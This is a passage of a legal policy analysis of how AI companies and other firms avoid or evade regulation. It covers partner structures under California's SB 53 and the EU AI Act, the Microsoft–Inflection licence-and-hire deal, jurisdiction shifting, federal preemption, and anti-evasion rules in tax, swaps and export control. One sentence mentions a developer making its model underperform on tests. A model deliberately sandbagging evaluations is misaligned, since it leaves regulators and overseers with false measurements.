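The developer gains even less by publishing the weights under a free licence and having a separate company charge for access to a hosted copy. The EU's exemption for open-source models would not cover S's model, because the act presumes that it poses systemic risk. Every other hosting company would also get the model for free, and the developer could not take the weights back.

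Neil Chilson's *More on SB 53*, written before the bill became law, describes a simpler route, in which a company with revenue above $500 million licenses and customises someone else's base model and so never becomes a large frontier developer. Chilson also warns that revenue thresholds can favour large buyers who outsource a regulated activity to smaller, exempt companies. He expected most large companies outside the AI industry to license models whether or not the bill passed, because training one is so expensive. This makes it hard to tell whether a company licenses a model to save money or to escape SB 53.

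### A taxonomy of avoision under the EU act

The most systematic list of such strategies is the taxonomy by Yew and colleagues, which sorts avoision under the EU AI Act into three tiers: scope, exemptions and categories. Companies in the first tier avoid the act altogether, while those in the last accept that it applies and try to reduce their obligations.

In the scope tier, a company arranges its product or sales so that the act does not apply. It might add a human reviewer or conventional software to an AI model and argue that the result is not an "AI system". Because people tend to defer to the machine's advice, the reviewer may change the legal classification without making the product any safer.

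The exemptions tier covers the act's allowances for scientific research and open-source software. A company could label commercial work as research, release a model as open source without its documentation, or release one that is too expensive for anyone else to run. The historical parallel is Japan's whaling programme, which killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research.

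In the categories tier, a company accepts that the act applies but aims for a more lightly regulated category. Chrysler similarly designed its 2001 mini-cruiser to count as a light truck under environmental rules. To avoid the import tax on light trucks, it imported the vehicles as passenger cars and then removed the rear seats. An AI company could describe a tool for schools, which the act treats as high-risk, as a general-purpose model that schools happen to use. It could also report only the benchmarks on which its model does poorly, or spread training over many devices so that the total computing is hard to calculate.

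Most partner structures belong in the categories tier, because they change which company is the provider. Yew and colleagues call this "finger-pointing". A provider can define a system's intended purpose narrowly, so that a customer who uses it for something riskier takes over the provider's duties. The customer can avoid those duties by steering the system with written prompts instead of retraining it, and arguing that this is not a substantial modification. In a precedent from European privacy law, Microsoft argued that schools, not Microsoft, had to tell students how their data was used.

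The paper covers only strategies that fit its definition of avoision. It often relies on precedents from other fields because, by its own account, few cases had been documented under the act itself, which was still new.

The taxonomy is therefore good evidence of where the act has gaps, but it cannot show how often companies use them. Its precedents are mostly cases in which somebody exploited a gap, and it does not count the companies that saw a similar gap and left it alone. Some of the precedents also ended badly for the company. Several defendants in American patent cases tried and failed to use an exemption for experiments to protect commercial work. The taxonomy also compares a developer that makes its model underperform on tests with Volkswagen, but Volkswagen had broken the law, so that example is closer to evasion than to avoision.

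### Licence-and-hire deals

The closest documented case of an AI company using an unusual structure comes from merger control. On 19 March 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired several former employees of Inflection, the start-up behind the chatbot Pi. They included two of Inflection's founders, one of whom, Mustafa Suleyman, became chief executive of Microsoft AI. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) understood that the hires made up almost all of Inflection's team.

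Microsoft did not buy the company. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes a set of separate agreements alongside the hiring:

- Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property.
- It paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any legal claims over the hiring.
- It increased a line of credit that it already provided to Inflection.
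- It agreed that some of the staff it had hired would give Inflection technical support for a time.

Inflection remained a separate company afterwards, so on paper no merger had taken place. The CMA still decided that it could review the deal. British merger law applies when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct, and an enterprise is a set of business activities, which need not be a whole company. The CMA found that Microsoft had acquired an enterprise because the team and the licence together let the staff continue Inflection's plans for consumer products inside Microsoft. It added that hiring a team with the relevant know-how might be enough even without other assets.

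The CMA put substance over form, much as a court does when it looks for the true lender. It had an advantage over most of those courts because its guidance already said that a group of employees and their know-how could be an enterprise. It had to decide only whether part of Inflection's business had moved, not which company owned that business.

The law also required Microsoft and the business it acquired to have a large enough combined share of a market. The CMA put their share of British visits to chatbot websites above 25%, with the acquired business adding at most five percentage points. It counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's, reasoning that Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI had given it the ability to influence OpenAI's policy. Looking past the deal's form allowed the CMA to review it, but the CMA cleared it without changes in September 2024 because Pi had few users and rivals did not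 regard it as a serious competitor.

It is unclear from the evidence whether Microsoft chose the structure to avoid merger review. Microsoft told the CMA that buying Inflection outright would have brought no real benefits, since it did not want a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported this account "to an extent" and also showed some additional motives, which the published decision leaves out.

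The CMA has been less willing to intervene in partnerships where the AI company kept its staff. It invited comments on the Microsoft/OpenAI partnership in December 2023 and decided in March 2025 that the partnership did not qualify for investigation (*Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*, 2023). British law recognises several degrees of control, from "material influence" to legal control, and the London law firm Macfarlanes, in *Open and shut*, calls the line between material influence and de facto control "not so bright". Macfarlanes adds that important terms of the partnership changed during the inquiry, possibly in response to it. FinWise and OppFi also amended their contract as the law developed, so that the bank kept part of each receivable.

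The CMA reached a similar result on Google's investment in Anthropic. It concluded that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic's commercial policy and emphasised that their computing and distribution agreements were not exclusive, according to the law firm Weil. That reasoning would count against L, which has an exclusive right to sell S's model and pays for all of its computing. However, material influence is a lower standard than full control, and SB 53's definition of an affiliate refers only to control.

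A licence-and-hire deal could also separate a frontier model from the people who understand it. Suppose Inflection had trained a model above 10^26 operations before its staff left. Inflection would have remained the frontier developer, with a duty to report safety incidents but almost nobody left to investigate them. Microsoft, as a licensee, would not have trained the model. The CMA observed that AI technology quickly becomes obsolete without continued development, so the gap would probably not last long. Once the team trained a successor at Microsoft, Microsoft would owe the full duties as its developer.

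All of these deals predate SB 53, so none was a response to it. They show that large companies already obtain much of the value of an AI developer without buying it, and that one regulator was willing to look past the legal form of such a deal when its statute allowed it to.

### Why companies may not bother

A partner costs an AI company much more than it costs a high-cost lender. OppFi gives FinWise 5% of each receivable plus some fees, and in return can charge an extra $853 on a $1,000 loan. In the S and L example, outsiders own 60% of S, so $600 million of a $1 billion profit would belong to them. L could try to recover the money by paying S very little for the model, but such a one-sided contract would strengthen California's argument that L controls S.

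The saving is small by comparison. L avoids writing a safety framework, summarising its risk assessments and risking fines of up to $1 million per violation. The major developers were publishing frameworks before the law required them to, so much of their saving would come from stopping something they had chosen to do. Business customers might notice and insist on similar documents in their contracts.

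Model weights are another obstacle. A loan has no secret that a bank could lose, but anyone who copies a model's weights has most of what the training run paid for. If L runs S's model on its own computers, both companies have to protect the weights, and a thief needs to break into only one company. A developer that lets a partner train its best model also depends on the partner's staff, who may leave or accept a competitor's offer, as Inflection's did.

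The gap in the S and L example does not arise in the best-known partnerships. OpenAI and Anthropic each earn far more than $500 million a year, so SB 53 treats them as large regardless of their relationships with Microsoft and Google. The gap matters more for a newer company that has raised enough money to train a frontier model but has little revenue.

These obstacles could weaken. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and each new duty makes an exempt partner more valuable. European law already creates a stronger incentive to use one than any of the American laws, since in the example a change of provider could reduce the maximum fine from $1.2 billion to €15 million. Even if L funds S for ordinary commercial reasons, with no intent to avoid regulation, and leaves the founders in control, California still receives no safety framework for the model.

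## Moving AI development or deployment to another jurisdiction

Without using a partner, a developer could also train models or rent computing power abroad, serve customers from abroad, or keep a product out of a strict market. These moves help a developer less than partnering with a Utah bank helps OppFi, because whether frontier AI laws apply depends mostly on who trained a model and where it is available, and very little on where the developer is based.

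| Move | EU AI Act | California's SB 53, on its wording | What the company may escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training abroad | Applies if the company puts the model on the EU market | Applies, because the definition of a developer mentions no place | Some copyright claims |
| Renting computing power abroad | Same | Same | Limits on exporting chips to its home country |
| Serving customers from abroad | Applies | Applies | Nothing on paper, though fines are harder to collect |
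| Withholding the product | Does not apply unless someone else brings the product to the EU | Applies if the company releases the model anywhere | The EU's duties for that model, but it also loses the sales |

### How far the EU AI Act reaches

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any provider that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers deployers in the Union, and foreign providers and deployers if people in the Union use their AI system's output. A company in Ohio that scores job applicants for an employer in Munich therefore falls under the act even without a European office.

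Recital 22, in the act's preamble, explains that the output rule is meant to prevent circumvention. But the recital refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", while Article 2 requires only that the output is used there. A company whose output reached Europe without its knowledge could cite the recital, although a recital can only help interpret an article, not override it.

The output rule applies to AI systems, not to general-purpose models on their own. So a developer that sells a model only in the United States does not become a European provider just because a customer's product sends answers to France.

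A foreign provider of a high-risk system or a general-purpose model must usually appoint an authorised representative in the EU, who keeps documents for regulators and acts as their contact. The representative holds none of the provider's money. If the provider has no assets in Europe, the power to restrict its model's access to the market matters more than the power to fine it.

A company could get around these rules, as Yew and colleagues suggest, by putting staff outside Europe between the AI and the Europeans it affects, then arguing that only a human decision reached the Union. It could also use AI models abroad to label the speech and images in a video, and have an ordinary rule-based program merge the labels into one search tag. Europeans would then receive only the tag, which a non-AI program produced.

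A regulator could reply that output is still used in the Union when someone passes it on in another form, and Recital 22 supports that reading. Taken too far, it would also cover a foreign consultant who asked a chatbot a question before writing a report for a European client. A court would have to decide how much the staff and the program each contributed, much as the judge in *Hewlett* had to decide whether FinWise's approvals were real.

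Moving servers out of the EU looks like a weaker strategy, since Article 2 depends on where the deployer is, not where its computers are. Google similarly argued that Illinois's biometric privacy law did not cover processing on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them through an Illinois internet address.

### Training abroad and renting chips abroad

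The place of training matters most for copyright. Yew and colleagues note that it is unsettled whether EU copyright law covers training outside the EU. Under Recital 106 of the AI Act, providers that sell in the EU should adopt the copyright policy the act requires, wherever they trained the model. A company could adopt the policy and still argue that a European photographer cannot sue it for copying done outside the EU.

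Training abroad protected Stability AI, a London company, from the central claim in a British copyright case, whatever its reasons for doing so. Getty Images sued the company for training an image generator on its photographs, but dropped that claim during the trial in June 2025 because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. In November a High Court judge rejected Getty's remaining argument that the model was itself an infringing copy.

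Frontier safety rules offer no similar advantage. A California company that trains a model in Norway has the same duties under SB 53 as one that trains in Nevada.

Chip export controls are easier to get around. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company can use such chips without importing them by renting servers abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia, each carrying 15 hard drives of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there with advanced Nvidia chips. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, lists such cloud workarounds among the ways Chinese firms adapted to the controls.

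Of the four moves, renting chips in a foreign data centre most resembles rent-a-bank lending. The data centre may lawfully own chips that its customer may not import, and the rental contract gives the customer most of the chips' value. Rules that restrict buyers based on who owns them, wherever the buyers are located, do not cover the customer, because it buys no chips. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that providing such computing might require a licence if the provider knew that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial models.

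The Remote Access Security Act, introduced in 2025, was written to let the Commerce Department control remote access to restricted chips as it controls their export. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Such a rule would bind American cloud companies most directly. A Malaysian data centre would have a reason to comply only if it wanted to keep buying American chips.

The federal government has already applied export controls to the use of models. On 12 June 2026, a directive blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Because such a rule depends on who the user is, a company could not avoid it by moving its servers abroad.

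### Serving a market from abroad, or leaving it

In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, how it handled Italians' personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. When a developer denies its jurisdiction, a European regulator depends heavily on app stores and other intermediaries that have European business to protect. DeepSeek had also published its model weights, and these intermediaries cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

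Other companies have held products back from the EU:

- Google opened its chatbot Bard to Americans and Britons in March 2023 but to the EU only in July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had asked for more information.
- Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features, citing the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. The features reached European iPhones the following spring.
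- Meta released its Llama 3.2 models in September 2024 under terms that denied people and companies based in the EU any rights to the versions that process images.

All these decisions came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Google and Apple were dealing with data protection and competition law, and Meta had complained more generally about unpredictable European regulation. The cases are good evidence that developers will postpone or give up European sales, but not that frontier safety rules would make them do so.

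Meta's terms did not let European developers build on the restricted models, but still let people in the EU use products that other companies had built with them.

A developer that withholds a frontier model from a jurisdiction protects people there less than a high-cost lender protects Illinois residents by staying out of the state, because the harms that frontier AI laws address can cross borders. For example, someone could use a model sold only in the United States to attack a European hospital's computers. The developer would have avoided the EU's duties, but Europeans would still bear part of the risk.

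Withholding a model from a single American state achieves even less. A developer that blocked Californian users would still have to publish the transparency report that SB 53 requires if it released the model anywhere else. The developer could challenge this requirement under the constitutional limits that led a judge to sever part of Oregon's lending law. Its case would be strongest if it had no staff, servers or customers in California.

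### Moving the company itself

Manus, which makes an AI agent, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. The move to Singapore did not put Manus beyond China's reach. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese law, including the rules on exporting technology.

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. He said within days that it had no plans to leave, and it stayed. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced that the company had committed to staying in the state. Bonta had leverage because he oversees charities, and a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. SB 53 gives him no similar power to keep a developer in California.

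### Federal preemption of state AI laws

An AI company that moved to Utah would not gain a right like FinWise's to export Utah's interest rates, because no federal law lets it follow only its home state's AI rules. OpenAI (2025) acknowledged in its proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan that preempting state laws would require an act of Congress.

The same proposals included an arrangement similar to a bank charter. Developers that joined a federal partnership would share information about their models and their risks and get relief from state rules on frontier model security. OpenAI described its partnership as "purely voluntary", while a bank cannot refuse its examiners.

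President Trump has tried to weaken state AI laws without an act of Congress. Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 directed the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge those laws. It also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comment on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

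The FTC's theory is weak against laws such as SB 53. Implied preemption requires a federal law for the state law to obstruct, and Congress has not passed one on frontier safety. Banks, by contrast, can point to sections 85 and 27. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would also not have to defer to the FTC's reading of its own statute.

Litigation may change state laws even before a court rules. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's act, which regulated AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. In May 2026, before a judge had decided either suit, Colorado replaced the act with a lighter law based on notice. The legislature had already amended the act before, so the suits may not have been the main cause of the change.

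xAI also sued over Minnesota's ban on AI tools that turn ordinary photographs into realistic nude images. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported that the Justice Department supported the company. The judge refused an injunction in September, largely because xAI had waited three months after the law passed to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed. Its claim rests on free speech, so a victory would not establish that federal law preempts state AI rules.

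In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but Congress dropped it from the final act. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

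The House draft led to the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two committees that day. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers regarding risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still apply their general laws and regulate companies that deploy AI.

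The bill would also give the federal government power to restrict models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) put the maximum penalty for violating a restriction order at $10 million per violation per day.

The FRONTIER Act, if passed, would replace some state duties with a single federal set, so a developer would gain nothing by moving to Utah or finding a partner there. It therefore would not reproduce rate exportation. An AI version of section 27 would let a developer follow its home state's rules everywhere, so a state could attract developers by having no rules, as South Dakota attracted Citibank's credit card business.

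Trahan has since proposed to weaken the bill's preemption. In her summary of 19 November, she calls for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Developers that sell nationally would still have to meet the strictest state's requirements. It would also be difficult to decide which law was more protective when one state requires a yearly audit and another a faster incident report. Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House controlled by Democrats.

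### Does regulation drive developers away?

OpenAI warned California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that duplicative state rules could leave California behind other states or even countries. It compared such rules to the state's environmental review law, which it blamed for making housing much harder to build. In its Action Plan proposals, OpenAI argued that China benefits from "regulatory arbitrage being created by individual American states" because states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.

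A Chinese developer could train a model above SB 53's threshold and publish the weights, and an American cloud company could then host the model. California would struggle to collect a fine from the developer, and the host would owe none of a developer's duties because it did not train the model. This enforcement gap is not regulatory arbitrage in Fleischer's sense, because no company restructures its business or moves. It is at least as strong a reason to regulate the hosting of foreign models as to exempt American developers.

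Abiri attributes to OpenAI the claim that arbitrage will drive development to places with minimal oversight, which goes further than the Action Plan proposals. OpenAI came closer to that claim in a British copyright consultation in April 2025, where it said that companies choose where to train partly for regulatory clarity and ease of compliance, as well as for the cost of infrastructure.

Abiri counters that oversight slows developers much less than the industry assumes. China has required security assessments of generative AI services since 2023, so developers who moved there would not escape regulation. Abiri also cites the law professor Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's lag in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, punitive bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets.

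The case that regulation helps developers is weaker. British financial start-ups that completed testing under their regulator's supervision attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but the regulator chose whom to admit and may have picked the stronger firms. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main catalyst for market growth, but the market was digital assets rather than AI. And Baidu waited about six months for the Chinese security assessment of its chatbot, a substantial delay in such a fast-moving field.

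Data on AI investment and computing capacity do not settle the dispute. Private AI investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, and the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity. Light federal regulation could help explain the American lead, but so could the deeper capital markets that Bradford emphasises.

In a survey by Tech Nation, a British start-up organisation, 43% of founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Britain had no general AI law for them to escape, and considering a move is much easier than making one. In 2025, Anthropic warned the US federal government that a shortage of energy, rather than regulation, might force American developers to relocate overseas.

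Frontier AI laws also give developers little reason to leave. A company that moved its headquarters out of California or the EU but kept selling there would pay for the move and still have nearly all the same duties. Relocation would be more plausible under a law that applied only to training within a state's borders, because a developer could escape it by training in a data centre elsewhere.

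## Anti-evasion rules in tax, derivatives and export control

Courts developed the true-lender doctrine to protect usury caps. American tax, derivatives and export-control law have their own anti-evasion rules. These rules differ most in whether the government must prove intent, which matters a great deal to a firm that restructures for several reasons.

### Tax and the purpose of a transaction

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all of the United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in another company. She wanted to sell those shares and keep the money. If United had given them to her directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead she created a new company, Averill, and had United transfer the shares to it. In return, Averill issued its stock to her. Six days after its creation, Averill dissolved and passed her the shares, which she sold for $133,333. The tax code let shareholders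 receive stock tax-free in a corporate reorganisation, so she reported only a capital gain of about $76,000, which was taxed at a lower rate.

Each step fitted the wording of the statute, and the Board of Tax Appeals ruled for Gregory in 1932. The Second Circuit reversed, though it accepted that "an elaborate scheme to get rid of income taxes" would have been harmless if she had carried out the kind of reorganisation Congress had in mind. *Tax Planning in the Economic Substance Era* (2023) compares this passage with the stricter modern test. The Supreme Court affirmed in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Averill had only passed on the shares and was never meant to do any other business. The Court agreed that people may lawfully arrange their affairs to pay less tax, but ruled against Gregory because her reorganisation had no other purpose.

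Courts later developed a related tool, the step-transaction doctrine, which treats formally separate steps as a single transaction. Judges use three tests, and any one of them may be enough:

- Binding commitment: when the parties took the first step, were they already obliged to take the last?
- End result: did they intend from the start to reach the final outcome?
- Mutual interdependence: would the early steps have been pointless without the later ones?

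Under the first test, a court would probably treat FinWise's loan and its sale to OppFi as one transaction, because OppFi had committed to buy the loan before the borrower signed.

The doctrine can depend on small differences in conduct. In *Commissioner v. Court Holding Co.* (1945), a company negotiated the sale of its apartment building, then transferred the building to its two shareholders, who completed the sale on much the same terms. The Supreme Court taxed the company as the seller. Five years later, in *United States v. Cumberland Public Service Co.*, the company had refused to sell from the beginning and its shareholders had negotiated for themselves. The Court did not tax the company, although the assets reached the buyer in much the same way.

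Congress wrote another judge-made rule, the economic substance doctrine, into section 7701(o) of the tax code through the *Health Care and Education Reconciliation Act of 2010*. Where the doctrine is "relevant", a transaction must change the taxpayer's economic position "in a meaningful way" apart from federal income tax, and the taxpayer must also have a substantial purpose apart from that tax. Some courts had previously accepted transactions that met either condition alone.

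The section also lets a taxpayer rely on expected pre-tax profit to defend a deal only if that profit is substantial compared with the expected tax benefit. A company that expected to earn $10,000 from a deal and save $5 million in tax could not rely on the $10,000. The New York State Bar Association's *Report on Codification of the Economic Substance Doctrine* (2011) highlighted this standard alongside the two-part test.

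A taxpayer who fails the test owes the tax plus a penalty of 20% of that tax, or 40% if the tax return did not disclose the transaction. For most tax penalties, a taxpayer can plead good faith or reliance on a competent adviser, but Congress removed that defence here, making the penalty strict liability.

For some years the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used the section sparingly, partly because its examiners needed approval from senior officials. It dropped that requirement in 2022 (Hodes and Silva, *Codified Economic Substance*, 2026). The tax lawyers Hani and Tebbs report that the IRS has since asserted the doctrine in several prominent disputes, including some in which taxpayers challenged the validity of IRS regulations. They argue that this significantly strains the statute's text.

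### Derivatives and wilful evasion

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something such as an interest rate or a commodity price. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 brought swaps under regulation. Section 721(c) required the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) to extend the definition of a swap to transactions and entities "structured to evade" the new rules.

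In 2012 the CFTC adopted a rule that treats a transaction as a swap if someone wilfully structured it to evade the Dodd-Frank Act. It also adopted Rule 1.6, which bans wilful evasion through activities abroad. Under both rules, a contract's label and paperwork are relevant but not decisive. The Securities and Exchange Commission received a similar power over security-based swaps but adopted no rule, reasoning that its antifraud and other powers already covered them.

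The CFTC interprets "wilfully" to mean intentionally or with reckless disregard. It does not treat a transaction as evasive if the parties structured it solely for legitimate business reasons. Considering the cost of regulation, or even trying to avoid it, does not by itself prove that a firm had no legitimate purpose. But the agency may find evasion if one of the firm's purposes was to evade the swap rules.

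The securities industry's trade association objected that firms rarely structure anything for a single purpose, so a promise to leave purely commercial deals alone would help almost nobody. The CFTC replied that it would consider all the facts of each case. A firm with mixed motives therefore cannot tell in advance how much weight the CFTC will give to its wish to avoid regulation.

Industry commenters wanted the CFTC to find evasion only where there was fraud or deceit, or where the transaction was unlawful on other grounds. The CFTC refused both limits, so its rules can cover a deal that breaks no other law, as in avoision. In one of its examples, two parties take a currency contract that would normally settle in four days and settle it early so that they can call it an immediate "spot" trade and avoid reporting it. The contract counts as a swap, and both parties face sanctions if both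 intended to evade. If one deceived the other about the reason for settling early, only the deceiver faces sanctions.

The CFTC first charged someone with violating Rule 1.6 in 2023, more than ten years after adopting the rule. It charged Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange based abroad, along with its founder, Changpeng Zhao, and its former compliance chief, Samuel Lim. Binance had announced that it could not serve Americans, but nearly 20% of its customers were in the United States (Johnson, 2023, *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson Regarding CFTC’s Landmark Resolution of Charges*). Customers with American internet addresses saw a pop-up window in which they had only to declare that they were elsewhere. Binance also suggested software that would disguise their location. The CFTC alleged that employees discussed these matters with American customers on an app set to delete messages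 automatically.

The settlement included $1.35 billion in repaid gains, a penalty of the same size for Binance and about $150 million in penalties for the two men. Those sums covered all the charges, including failures to register and supervise, so they do not show what a violation of Rule 1.6 alone would cost. The case also did little to clarify the business-purpose test, because the defendants settled and the evidence of deceit was strong.

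The CFTC has become less active since then. It brought 58 enforcement actions in fiscal 2024 and 11 after 20 January 2025, according to FIA (2026), a futures industry trade association. In 2025 the acting chairman told staff to charge digital-asset firms with registration violations only if the firms knew of the requirement and wilfully broke it (Mondaq, *Shifting Enforcement Priorities at the CFTC and the SEC*). In March 2026 the exchange KuCoin settled a CFTC registration case involving about 1.54 million American users for $500,000 (Orrick, *CFTC obtains $500K penalty against digital asset exchange operator*, 2026). It had already agreed to pay nearly $300 million in a separate criminal case.

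### Export control and foreign subsidiaries

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces American export controls. Paragraph (h) of BIS's *§ 764.2 Violations* prohibits any transaction or other action "with intent to evade" those controls. Paragraph (a) prohibits conduct contrary to the regulations and does not mention intent. An exporter who ships a controlled item without the required licence can therefore be liable for an honest mistake, but a charge of evasion requires proof of intent.

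The weak point in export controls was the Entity List, which names foreign companies that Americans may not supply without a licence. Until 2025 a listing covered a company's branches but not its subsidiaries, because a subsidiary is "legally distinct" from its parent. An American firm could supply an unlisted subsidiary with anything the general controls on its country allowed, as long as the listed parent was not a party to the deal. It was evasion if the subsidiary secretly bought for its parent, but the government had to discover and prove it.

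Commerce tried to keep up by listing subsidiaries by name. It listed the Chinese telecoms company Huawei with 68 affiliates in May 2019, then added 46 more that August and another 38 a year later. It listed Inspur, a Chinese maker of servers for AI and other uses, in March 2023 but did not list six of its subsidiaries until March 2025.

In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending its restrictions on listed companies, by default, to any foreign company they own by 50% or more, directly or indirectly. The agency said in the Federal Register (2025) that the old approach could encourage listed companies to set up new foreign firms to deceive exporters. It took the 50% threshold from the Treasury's rules on financial sanctions.

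The rule adds together the stakes of listed owners. In BIS's example, listed company A owns 35% of company C and listed company B owns 15%, so C is covered, and the stricter of its owners' restrictions applies. If C owns half of company D, D is covered too, even though A and B's combined indirect stake in D is only 25%. The exporter must find out who owns its customer. If it knows that a listed company is among the owners but cannot determine the percentage, it must resolve the question, apply for a licence or find an exception before shipping.

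The rule took effect on 29 September 2025 and applied for six weeks. The United States suspended it for every country from 10 November, as one of several concessions in trade talks with China (Thompson Hine, *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule*, 2025). The suspension brought the "legally distinct" test back into force. In November 2026 BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027 (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). In the same week, China extended the suspension of its own controls on 16 American entities by two months (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026).

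Nobody can yet say how well the rule would have worked. However, BIS still uses ownership tests. Its November 2026 rule on remote access to advanced chips applies based on where a data-centre customer's ultimate parent is headquartered (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

### Intent, proof, notice and penalties

| Rule | Must the government prove intent? | Who carries the burden of proof? | What notice do firms get? | Penalty |
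|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic substance (tax) | No, although the taxpayer's purpose is part of the test | Usually the taxpayer | A two-part test, with no official list of the transactions it covers | The tax, plus 20% or 40% of it |
| Swaps anti-evasion rules | Yes, or reckless disregard | The CFTC | Published guidance and some safe harbours, but no bright line | The swap rules apply, with fines and repayment of gains |
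| Ban on export evasion | Yes | BIS | A general prohibition | Fines of up to twice the transaction's value or a fixed sum, whichever is higher, and loss of export privileges |
| 50% ownership rule (suspended) | No | BIS, but the exporter must establish ownership | An exact percentage, although ownership records may be private | Same as for export evasion |

Criminal penalties, including prison, are also available for wilful violations in all three fields.

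The burden of proof matters most when the firm holds the evidence. A taxpayer knows why it entered a transaction, so requiring it to show a purpose other than tax is less harsh than it may sound. The CFTC has to prove a firm's state of mind from its messages and conduct, which is easier when the firm tells customers how to hide their location, as Binance did. The 50% rule does not depend on state of mind, but it makes the exporter responsible for facts that its customer holds and may conceal.

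True-lender law generally does without intent as well, although the totality test in Illinois's act is an exception.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers call a fixed test, such as 50% ownership, a rule, and an open-ended one, such as economic substance, a standard. The usual objection to anti-evasion standards is that they punish lawful planning. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine*, taxpayers may generally rely on the tax code's detailed provisions when planning. A standard applied years later can take away a result those provisions allowed.

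Many ordinary decisions have a tax motive, such as borrowing instead of issuing shares because interest is deductible. Congress's tax staff said in 2010 that section 7701(o) was not meant to disturb basic choices of this kind, but the statute does not list them. In *Patel v. Commissioner*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that a judge must decide whether the economic substance doctrine is relevant to a transaction before applying its two-part test. The Tax Court agreed in 2025 that relevance is a separate question. Without that step, the IRS could apply the test to any choice that saved tax.

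The objection to a bright line is that planners can easily get around it. If A sold one percentage point of C to an unlisted friend, the listed companies would hold 49% and the 50% rule would no longer cover C, though A might still control it in practice. For this reason, the CFTC refused to define safe conduct precisely, saying that a bright-line test could give wrongdoers "a roadmap for structuring evasive transactions".

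Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules suit frequent conduct, because lawmakers can work out the answer once for everyone, while standards suit conduct that is rare or varied. David Weisbach pointed out in 1999 that tax planning can make rare conduct common. Almost nobody would create a company for six days without a tax reason, so a legislator drafting the reorganisation rules could sensibly ignore the possibility. But once the rules give such a company a tax advantage, advisers will sell the scheme widely. With a background standard, legislators do not have to foresee each scheme, so the ordinary rules can stay simpler.

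Taxpayers can plan around standards too. After *Cumberland*, a well-advised owner could avoid the result in *Court Holding* by negotiating the sale personally from the start. The owners taxed under the standard were those who had begun the deal in the corporation's name, perhaps only because they had worse advice.

The objection about lawful planning is stronger against some of these rules than others. The swap anti-evasion rules require intent, and the CFTC gave firms some certainty by exempting genuine contracts for later delivery of goods and contracts that a regulated trading venue has certified. The 50% rule penalises honest mistakes, but it gives exporters a number to check. Section 7701(o) has an uncertain test and a penalty with no good-faith exception, so a taxpayer who reasonably misjudged the law pays at the same rate as one who gambled on not being caught. Disclosing the transaction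 halves the penalty, which reduces the problem for honest taxpayers but does not remove it.

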